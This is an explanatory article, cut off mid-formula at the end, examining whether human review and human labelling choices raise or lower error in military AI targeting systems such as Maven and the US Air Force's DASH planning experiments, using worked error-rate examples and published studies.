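# Does human involvement make military AI more or less accurate?

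## What counts as error, and where people enter the system

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find patterns in data, recommend actions or control equipment. Most newer systems learn their rules from examples. Some systems schedule aircraft maintenance or translate intercepted speech, and their errors are mostly a nuisance. Errors matter far more when the output informs a decision to attack, because a wrong output can kill civilians or leave a real threat in place.

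People shape military AI systems before anyone uses them, by choosing the data, labels, tests and rules. During use, people also review what the software reports or supervise a weapon that it controls. Public debate tends to confuse two questions: whether human choices are a main source of the uncertainty in these systems, and whether human control lowers or raises error. Answering the first does not settle the second. Careless labelling, for example, is a human mistake, but a human reviewer may be the only one who catches its effects.

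### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, involves people in both ways. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. The data company Palantir builds it. Its inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and written reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

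The system displays a map and video feeds on which image-recognition models have drawn a yellow box around each potential target. Users can confirm or correct the labels. They can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result, all from the same screen. Language models answer typed questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story that Newsmax ran as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

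### Counting errors

Suppose drones film 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers and 950 are trucks, buses and cars. Software scores each vehicle and reports it as a launcher if the score is above a threshold. Somebody later establishes what every vehicle was, and that record is the ground truth. The invented counts below compare the software's output with it.

| | Really a launcher | Really something else | Total |
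|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as a launcher | 40 | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| Not reported | 10 (false negatives) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a non-target identified as a target, and a false negative is a real target that was missed. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the software got right, here 970 out of 1,000, or 97 per cent. But the base rate, the share of real targets among everything examined, is only 5 per cent, so software that never reported anything would still score 95 per cent. A commander would learn more from two other figures in the same table: one report in three was wrong (20 of 60), and the software missed one launcher in five (10 of 50).

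The two errors also harm different people. A false positive can lead to an attack on a bus, while a false negative leaves a launcher free to fire at somebody. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so calling a system "more accurate" can obscure a choice about who bears the risk.

### Error and uncertainty

An error is a wrong output. Uncertainty means not knowing how likely an error is, or where it is. Software can wrongly identify a bus as a launcher with a score of 0.99 and correctly identify a launcher with a score of 0.51. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) warns against confusing a model's predictive uncertainty with its measured performance, and concludes that trust in a model has to rest on evaluating it against something outside the model.

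Researchers usually split uncertainty into an irreducible part, called aleatoric, and a reducible part, called epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, traces the irreducible part to things like label noise and overlapping classes. For example, a launcher and a tanker lorry may look the same in a blurred image, and training on more blurred images will not help tell them apart. The reducible part comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data should fix.

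The split is less firm than the names suggest. The same paper points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce the "irreducible" part. For example, a thermal camera might tell the launcher from the lorry. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model may find structure in what another model treats as noise. The size of the "irreducible" part therefore depends on which sensor and model somebody chose.

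Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the other half of the split with a small mathematical construction. A hidden fact has two equally likely values. In situation A, every label is a coin toss unrelated to the hidden fact, while in situation B the label equals its value. The software is trained only on data from A, then asked about B. Its uncertainty stays at that of a fair coin however many examples from A it has, but a single example from B removes all of it. Young therefore adds a further category, uncertainty that disappears only when people change where the data come from.

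*The Machine Got it Wrong?*, an essay by Arthur Holland Michel in Just Security, gives a similar military example. Software may treat people digging beside a road at night as insurgents planting bombs, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. More footage from a country where crews don't work at night would not reveal the problem. Such a gap between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift.

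Young's construction is deliberately extreme, and real training data will often overlap a little with the conditions of use, but a small overlap may not be enough. In a noisy version of the construction where one example in 10,000 comes from B, a training set of 5,000 still leaves, on average, at least a quarter of the reducible uncertainty. The software may not warn of this uncertainty either. Engineers often estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but Young proves that under some training conditions the disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same.

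So people's choices of sensor, model and data source account for some of the uncertainty in these systems, but none of these papers measures how much in a fielded military system. Smoke, bad weather and enemy decoys add uncertainty whatever the designers chose.

Holland Michel goes further, arguing that a computer produces exactly the outputs its code dictates unless someone hacks it or it malfunctions, so the fault for a wrongful attack lies with humans. This is a serious argument about legal responsibility, but it is less helpful for finding errors, because it makes every error human by definition and gives no way to tell a bad label from a bad threshold. It is more useful to ask which choice would have changed the output if someone had made it differently.

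### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes the two but notes that both can use the same target-recognition tools.

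The distinction changes what happens after a false positive. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people using phone and messaging records, social-media connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A wrong score leads to an attack only if somebody acts on it. Some anti-radar missiles, by contrast, choose the final target themselves within limits that people set beforehand, and there may be no further check to catch a misidentification after launch. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. Claims about accuracy also often don't apply across systems, and should name the system too.

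The border between autonomous weapons and decision support is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of the platform behind Maven can be so automated that a person approves the target and the software handles the remaining steps between sensor and weapon. Such a system still counts as decision support, even though the approval is the last human act before the weapon fires.

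A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. US targeting doctrine now covers both. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026, weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new text describes current practice as in-the-loop and discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

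### Human decisions over the life of a system

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, think the image of a loop focuses attention too narrowly on the operator at the screen. They work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research arm, and their paper draws on four years of work by a NATO research group. Their life cycle runs from law and policy through design, testing, preparation and the mission to a debrief, then repeats. Setting aside law and policy, and dividing design into requirements, data and model training, leaves seven points at which somebody makes a decision that affects error.

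**Requirements.** Officials decide what the system is for, what it should treat as a target, and how to divide tasks between software and people. Boardman and McNeish suggest writing human control into the specification. One of their sample clauses would require the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act on it. The brackets mark a blank for each project to fill in, and choosing three seconds instead of three minutes would produce a very different system.

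**Data.** People choose which images go into the training set and how each is labeled. Holland Michel asks how many examples of children wielding sticks such a set contains. If it has none, the software has had little chance to learn to tell a child with a stick from an adult with a gun.

**Model training.** In older, rule-based software, a programmer writes down the assumptions, such as that any object flying towards the user at more than 300 knots is a potential threat. A machine-learning system can learn much the same rule from labelled examples. Both will flag airliners, which often fly faster than that, but an engineer can read the written rule and may have trouble finding the learned one. Engineers still choose the kind of model and its training goal, and they are responsible for the code around it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that,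 under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

**Testing.** Testers choose the cases, the ground truth and the pass mark, and any recognition score for Maven depends on such choices. Boardman and McNeish want tests to cover the human role as well as the software, across the full range of places and uses that planners intend. They also want the system tested again once it is connected to others.

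When **fielding** a system, commanders decide where, when and against what to use it, and how to train its operators. They can limit its use to an area or a period and set conditions for aborting. Moving software to a new theatre can cause distribution shift even if the code is unchanged. Holland Michel doubts that anyone can remove all bias from such systems, and thinks the best one can do is keep them out of situations where the bias is likely to matter.

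During use, operators accept the system's output or override it, which means rejecting or changing it, rightly or wrongly. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when its accuracy would justify following it. Target vetting, a check of the intelligence behind a proposed target, should also take place before approval. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of control at this point. The person needs a real choice of actions, a way to change what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and some ability to predict what it will do next. A person who lacks these may have only "nominal human control", a place in the procedure but no influence on the outcome. Sometimes live supervision is not feasible because the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon must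 respond too fast, or one operator has too many systems to watch. Control then has to come from limits set in advance.

**Review after use.** In the debrief, staff ask whether the system and its users worked as intended, and what they should report, correct or retrain. Boardman and McNeish consider this especially important after retraining or a move to a new environment. The debrief also affects whether anyone counts the errors. If nobody establishes what was at the site of a strike, a false positive can stay in the records as a success and may become a wrong label in the next training set.

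Boardman and McNeish describe the points at which people can act in a system. They report no error rates, so their paper cannot show that more human involvement at any of these points makes a system more accurate.

### More accurate than what?

A claim that human involvement improves accuracy requires a comparison among the machine alone, people alone, and both together. Here, "the machine alone" means that nobody reviews its output during use, although the choices people made before it was fielded are still built into it.

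The right comparison depends on the decision. An army deciding whether to buy the software should compare people who use it with people who don't. To decide whether to keep a human reviewer, it should compare the same output with and without review. Comparing the machine with people working separately is the easiest test to run, but it does not predict how well they will do together. Reviewers who reject good reports and accept bad ones can make the pair perform worse than the machine alone.

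The best-known public figure on Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system, matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Comparing people with and without the software is useful, but this comparison sets an exercise against a war, and it measures staffing and efficiency without counting false positives. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases that claim on the interface, which lets people validate the AI's labels, and gives no error counts. The ICRC report has a similar gap. It relays a common view that decision-support systems are less prone to error than methods without computers, but one of the studies it cites measured speed, finding that such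 a tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. A test of accuracy would give the same images to the software, to analysts without it and to analysts using it, and would count each group's false positives and false negatives against the same ground truth.

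## When a human check lowers error and when it raises it

A person who reviews a machine's output can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce.

### The error rate after review

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those wrong outputs and spoils a share f of the right ones by overriding them. Two sorts of error remain: wrong outputs that the reviewer let through, which make up e(1 − d) of the total, and right outputs that the reviewer spoiled, which make up (1 − e)f. Therefore:

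error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. Review removes e·d and adds (1 − e)·f, so it lowers the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. This means more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be correct. The cases below use invented numbers.

| Machine's error rate (e) | Wrong outputs corrected (d) | Right outputs spoiled (f) | Corrected per 1,000 outputs | Spoiled per 1,000 outputs | Error rate after review |
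|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 14% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 5 | about 20 | 2.48% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same reviewer, who catches half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly rejects one good output in fifty. This reviewer cuts the poor machine's error rate by about a third but more than doubles the good machine's.

Upgrading the software can turn a useful human check into a harmful one, even if the reviewer's performance stays the same, because a more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more right outputs to spoil. Suppose a reviewer catches half the machine's mistakes. If the machine has a 10 per cent error rate, the check lowers error as long as the reviewer spoils less than about 5.6 per cent of the right outputs. At a 1 per cent error rate, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who spoils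 2 per cent therefore helps the first machine and harms the second. The army is still better off with the upgrade, since the final error rate falls from 6.8 to 2.48 per cent, but it would do better still if the reviewer overrode the machine less often and with better reason.

A better reason usually means having information that the machine lacks. A reviewer might instead ignore the machine and redo the whole job, getting a yes-or-no question right a share h of the time whatever the machine answered. Then d equals h, f equals 1 − h, and the formula reduces to 1 − h, the reviewer's own error rate. Redoing the work therefore raises the error rate if the machine is the more accurate of the two. A reviewer who steps in only where they have relevant local knowledge, for example that road crews in this country dig at night, can help even if the machine is more accurate than they are on most other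 cases.

The formula assumes that every correction gives the right answer. This always holds for a yes-or-no question, because rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves a right "no". It can fail when there are more possible answers. For example, a reviewer may see that a vehicle isn't a missile launcher but relabel it an ammunition lorry when it is a milk tanker. If only six in ten corrections give the right answer, the error rate in the top row rises from 6.8 to 8.8 per cent.

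A person's d and f also vary with the situation. The mistakes a good machine still makes may be the hardest to see, in which case d falls as the machine improves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, makes error detection depend on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of spotting them, and how well the available interventions work. It also warns that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, which the formula counts under f.

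To estimate d and f, an experiment must show people both right and wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses such a design to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. Each participant classified aircraft in ten scenarios, answering once before and once after a recommendation that was sometimes inaccurate. The share of inaccurate recommendations followed by a correct second answer corresponds to d, and the share of accurate recommendations followed by a wrong second answer corresponds to f.

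### Unequal errors and shared mistakes

So far every error has counted equally, which is a poor assumption for targeting. In the earlier example of 1,000 filmed vehicles, the software reported 60 launchers, 20 of them wrongly, and missed 10 real ones. A lenient reviewer of those 60 reports might reject 10 of the 20 false ones and 4 of the 40 correct ones, while a strict reviewer might reject 15 of the false ones and 16 of the correct ones.

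| | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Lenient reviewer | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Strict reviewer | 5 | 26 | 31 |

The strict reviewer produces more total errors than having no reviewer. Compared with no reviewer, the strict one prevents 15 of the 20 possible attacks on buses and lorries but misses 16 more launchers. Compared with the lenient reviewer, the strict one spares five more harmless vehicles but misses 12 more launchers. Choosing the strict reviewer over the lenient one therefore makes sense only if one wrongful attack is at least as bad as 2.4 missed launchers. Some people would equate a wrongful attack with far more missed launchers than that, and others, thinking of where the missiles land, with far fewer.

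False negatives rise in both rows of the table. This kind of review can never reduce them, because the reviewer sees only what the software reported. To find any of the ten missed launchers, somebody would have to search the 940 vehicles that the software did not report, of which about one in 94 is a launcher. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore guards only against false positives.

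Adding a second reviewer reduces errors further if the two people make their mistakes independently. In the earlier example, the machine has a 10 per cent error rate, and a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong outputs and introduces errors into 2 per cent of the right ones brings that down to 6.8 per cent. A second person who reviews everything again, with the same rates of correction and error, brings it down to about 5.3 per cent.

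Now suppose that the mistakes the first reviewer missed all come from one out-of-date database entry, and that the second reviewer uses the same database. Neither can catch those mistakes, however careful they are. The second reviewer can still undo half of the first one's bad overrides, but adds some new ones, and the final error rate is about 7.8 per cent. That is higher than with one reviewer, even though two people have now approved the file. These numbers are invented, but out-of-date records are a practical problem, and one is at issue in the Minab school strike.

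The reliability of an approval depends on how many separate sources support it. A second officer who has a new photograph, or who phones someone near the site, may catch an error that five officers reading the same file would miss.

### What experiments on teams have found

Researchers outside the armed forces have often compared people, machines and teams of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so that studies with different measures can be compared.

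Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large, but they fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The gain over people alone is relevant to deciding whether to buy software. The more relevant result for deciding whether to keep a reviewer is that, where the AI alone beat the people alone, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI. Where the people were better, the team beat both by 0.46.

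One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows that the effect of human involvement depends heavily on how accurate people are without the AI. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI.

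Those percentages also put limits on d and f. The bird classifiers cut the error rate from 27 per cent to 10, so they corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. The readers of hotel reviews must have changed at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the algebra well, since a reviewer needs skill at the task to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

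The kind of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when they had to choose among fixed options (−0.27), which is roughly what an officer does when approving or rejecting a target. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it rested on only 34 results and was not distinguishable from zero. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, which suggests that adding them to the screen may not fix a weak human check. Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer that designers give the AI only the parts of a job it clearly does better, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, too few for a firm result.

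These results may not carry over fully to a targeting cell, because the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and the AI dates from 2023 or earlier. The results also varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues attributed 97.7 per cent of the variation to real differences among the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, including Maven. The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI team, because it uses the better of two noisy scores as the benchmark. Even with these limits, the results don't support the assumption that adding a person makes a good machine safer.

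Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". They cite the meta-analysis as evidence that overseers miss errors or fail to intervene effectively. They also set out three increasingly demanding goals for oversight: taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either the human or the AI would alone.

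### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force ran the closest military tests in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each of three events in Las Vegas, software teams built planning tools in a week or two. The Air Force then compared the results with those of battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Most of the figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs office.

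In the first event, battle managers had to decide which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. They ran one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions were seven times faster with the software, which also produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error". Because everybody worked without the software first, some of the improvement could come from practice. If the machine and human error rates are equal, the error rate of the two combined depends entirely on d and f, which Henley does not report.

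The task in DASH 2, in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon against an already identified target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* again reports that the software was as accurate as people. The size of its speed advantage is less clear. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, said recommendations arrived sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a factor of 400 based on plans per minute, since the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds and people produced three in about 16 minutes.

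Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of those quick plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, he said, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. As Breaking Defense notes, a person needs more expertise to catch errors like these than to catch absurd ones. Claude's answer to the bad plans was to keep a human in the loop to make sure they were all viable. That check relies on d, which subtle errors would lower.

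Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A reviewer checking outputs one at a time would have to correct two-thirds of the bad recommendations, without spoiling any good ones, to get the same result. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for work in which developers study many outputs together and then redesign or retrain the system. People still remove the error, but they do it once, in the code, for every later user.

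In DASH 3, held in September 2025, people and software drew up whole courses of action. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The best software took less than a minute and scored 97 per cent.

Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers wanted the participants under stress and outside their normal training. The participants, mostly Air Force personnel, had about 20 pages of new documents to absorb beforehand and one hour to solve problems that spanned land, sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes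 for what the participants normally use. The 48 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how experienced planners perform on familiar work.

The 97 per cent was the best tool's result, and Henley gives no average for the seven teams. That result also depended a good deal on human work, because the tool's maker had converted the spreadsheets and the written briefings by hand into a form its software could process. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

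Henley does not say who scored the plans as "viable" or by what standard. The closest thing to a standard is in an article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, about an earlier experiment by the same team. That experiment judged the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, and its leader wanted options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". A plan could meet that description and still target the wrong building. DASH 2 took the target's identity as given, and the published scores for DASH 3 do not count false positives, so neither shows how accurately the software or the people would have identified what to attack.

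If a planning tool did produce good plans 97 per cent of the time in the field, an officer who caught half of the bad ones would have to reject fewer than about one in 65 of the good ones to lower the overall error rate. We don't know whether the DASH 3 participants could have done that, because Henley compares them with the software and gives no score for the two together. Checking a plan may be much easier than writing one under pressure. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Building on a draft is closer to the creative tasks in the meta-analysis than to accepting or rejecting a target, so planners may gain from the software in a way that target reviewers don't.

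A larger event in May 2026 combined tools from the first three. The operators acted as expert evaluators, testing the software's logic and reporting its faults to developers sitting behind them. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain who said the team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but gives no error rates. Ohlund later told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was "ongoing".

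### More targets, more errors

Speed affects accuracy indirectly, because a fast tool can produce more suggestions than a person has time to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Somebody who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. The software ranked its suggestions, so in practice a battle manager would look only at the top few and could catch mistakes only in those.

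The number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an example in which a traditional process led by people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. If the traditional process were wrong 10 per cent of the time and the AI-assisted one 5 per cent (both rates are invented), the traditional process would produce 10 wrong targets a year and the assisted one about 912 out of 18,250. To produce only 10, the assisted process would need an error rate of about one in 1,800.

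The larger number of targets also leaves less time to check each one. A vetting staff with 2,400 working hours a year could spend 24 hours on each of 100 targets. With 18,250 targets, it would have about eight minutes for each, which is hardly enough to find a second source. An army could hire more people, but part of the software's appeal is that it saves staff.

A defender of the software can fairly reply that if the army was going to attack 18,250 targets anyway, cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to 5 would prevent about 912 mistaken attacks. The result depends on whether the software changes how many targets an army attacks or only how it finds them.

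Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, believes it may well change the number. With Yuval Shany he argues that the laws of war forbid some attacks but never require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find and hit that many targets. Software that supplies targets faster removes the practical limit, and armies drift towards doing the most the law allows. The worry would remain even if the error rate were zero, because all 50 daily targets could be genuine military objects and the total destruction could still be far greater than before.

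This exposes a gap in the formula. If a reviewer declines to attack a correctly identified target because they think the war can be won without the attack, the refusal adds to f and counts as an error. On Shereshevsky and Shany's view, however, that reviewer may be exercising the restraint that the law leaves to armies.

One remedy they consider is a stricter rule on proportionality, the ban on civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military gain. The law could presume a software-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that someone would have to define "high-value", and that an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. He also acknowledges that the argument about restraint is theoretical. In a bitter urban war, an army without the software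 might simply strike as many targets as its staff could find, and he says that only further empirical study can show how much destruction would be prevented by not using the software.

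## How people put error into the data and the training

A reviewer works with output that already contains the machine's errors. People determine much of the machine's error rate before it is used, when they choose the examples the software learns from and label what each one shows.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, compare this to fitting a curve through points on a graph. The curve stays close to the truth where the points are dense but may be far off where there is a gap. The model still gives an answer in those gaps, with no sign that the answer may be wrong. It also copies human prejudices in the labels.

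Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), writes that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers built and tested it on. Such data are hard to collect in war, so he expects failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Any single failure may be impossible to anticipate, but several kinds of failure follow quite predictably from choices people make when they assemble the data.

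### Choosing sensors and places

The choice of sensor limits what the software can learn. Infrared cameras don't record colour, as Holland Michel points out in Just Security, so a model can't learn from infrared footage to tell a white lorry from a green one of the same shape. If a camera can't see through a roof, a labeller may wrongly mark an occupied building as empty. Location data can also be imprecise. Holland Michel's ICRC report cites a Human Rights Watch finding that the GPS coordinates US forces often used early in the Iraq war were accurate only to within 100 metres. If labellers used coordinates like these to mark an arms depot on a photograph, they would sometimes mark a neighbouring building instead.

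To find such errors, somebody has to compare a sample of the labels with a different source, such as a colour photograph or a site visit.

Where people collect the training footage also affects accuracy. Suppose that 90 per cent of the footage comes from deserts and 10 per cent from cities, and that the model is right 98 per cent of the time in deserts and 70 per cent in cities. Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from the same collection, so they would measure 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or 95.2 per cent. An army that used the model in a city would get 70 per cent. The drop comes from distribution shift, and the overall score hides it. Separate scores for deserts and cities would show the problem before anyone fielded the system. If the developers had no city footage, they would have to collect and label some first.

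Even subtle changes in how people collect data can cause errors. As an example, the ICRC report cites a 2021 Defense One story about an Air Force targeting system that seemed to succeed 90 per cent of the time but actually succeeded about 25 per cent of the time.

### Choosing what the labels mean

Some labels describe what a camera recorded, such as "person holding a long object". Others, such as "combatant", add a judgement about what it means. Holland Michel calls these judgements assumptions, and in many of his examples they are wrong because the behaviour has an innocent explanation. He cites reports that systems used in Gaza treat regular changes of phone number, in combination with other signs, as evidence that someone is a combatant. But civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phone or their service in the war. An American data-analysis system called SKYNET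 used location and phone use to estimate the probability that someone belonged to Al Qaeda. It gave a well-known journalist a higher probability than many actual members, though reporters who cover militants go to the same places as militants for their work.

If every labeller follows the same mistaken rule, such as flagging people who change their phone numbers, hiring more labellers won't correct the error. Testing won't reveal it either if the test labels come from that rule, because the software will score well for flagging the same people. To find the error, somebody has to check independently who a sample of those people really were.

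The list of categories can also be too short or too rigid. A model whose only categories are "launcher" and "truck" has to label a crane as one or the other. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, one of the ten widely used test sets it covers. For 597 of these photographs, most of the people checking thought that both the original label and a suggested alternative fitted the picture, and for 293 they thought that neither did.

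People also choose the unit that the software judges. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95 per cent of image patches, in a factory-style task where one item can take up 30 patches. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. The same calculation would apply to a satellite image cut into 30 tiles, so a buyer should ask whether "95 per cent" refers to tiles or to whole images.

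### What labellers miss

Labelling overhead images is slow and tedious. Annotators for *xView* (2018), a public collection of these images with 60 classes of object, had several training sessions, and reviewers checked their work one square kilometre at a time. The instructions were to skip objects less than about 20 per cent visible and to draw a separate box around every building, but in dense areas annotators still sometimes drew one box around a group of buildings. A model trained on those boxes may treat a depot and the house beside it as one object.

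Missing labels seem to be a bigger problem than wrong ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four standard collections of street and everyday photographs. Experts then checked 500 or 600 images from each collection and counted the visible objects missing from the old and new labels.

| Collection | Objects missed by the original labels | Objects missed after relabelling |
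|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The KITTI figure overstates the labelling error, because KITTI's makers deliberately marked some areas as "don't care" and the experts counted objects there too. Most of the 22,710 unlabelled objects that relabelling found were also small, and only 961 were both at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for most annotators to agree on. Missing small objects still matters for military use, since vehicles filmed from a high-flying drone often appear small. These rates come from ordinary photographs, so the rate for drone footage could be higher or lower.

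A missing label causes errors in both training and testing. In training, the software treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background, so an unlabelled launcher teaches it to ignore launchers, which leads to false negatives. In testing, if the software correctly finds a launcher that the labeller missed, the detection is counted as a false positive.

Software can help find some of these mistakes, but not all. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tried was also one of the simplest. It listed the objects that a detector reported but the labels lacked, starting with those the detector scored highest, and a person still had to check each one. On COCO, at its best setting, the method found about half of the label errors, and about 38 per cent of the objects it flagged were real errors.

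### Settling disagreements

Annotators may disagree about what a marked object is. A common solution is to ask several of them and take the majority answer. But if six of 11 annotators call a vehicle a launcher, a majority vote gives it the same label as a vehicle that all 11 call a launcher, and the model learns to treat both as certain.

Penquitt and colleagues instead kept the split in votes among at least 11 annotators, known as a soft label. In their early experiments, training on soft labels brought the model's confidence only slightly closer to people's. The team suggests that current training methods suit single answers better. Keeping the votes would still let a commander see which kinds of image people have trouble reading, information that a majority vote discards.

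Adding voters also doesn't help when none of them knows what the object is. If 11 people have never seen a particular launcher, they may all call it a tanker. Relabelling cut the share of missed objects by at least half but did not measurably reduce the share of objects labelled with the wrong class, which was between 1 and 5 per cent both before and after.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

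Developers use the labels in a test as ground truth, so if some of the labels are wrong, the score will be wrong even if the model's answers are correct.

Take a test with two possible answers, and let a be the model's true accuracy and r the share of labels that are wrong. Assume that the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. The model's answer matches the label if both are right, or if both are wrong, because with two possible answers there is only one way to be wrong. Therefore:

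measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

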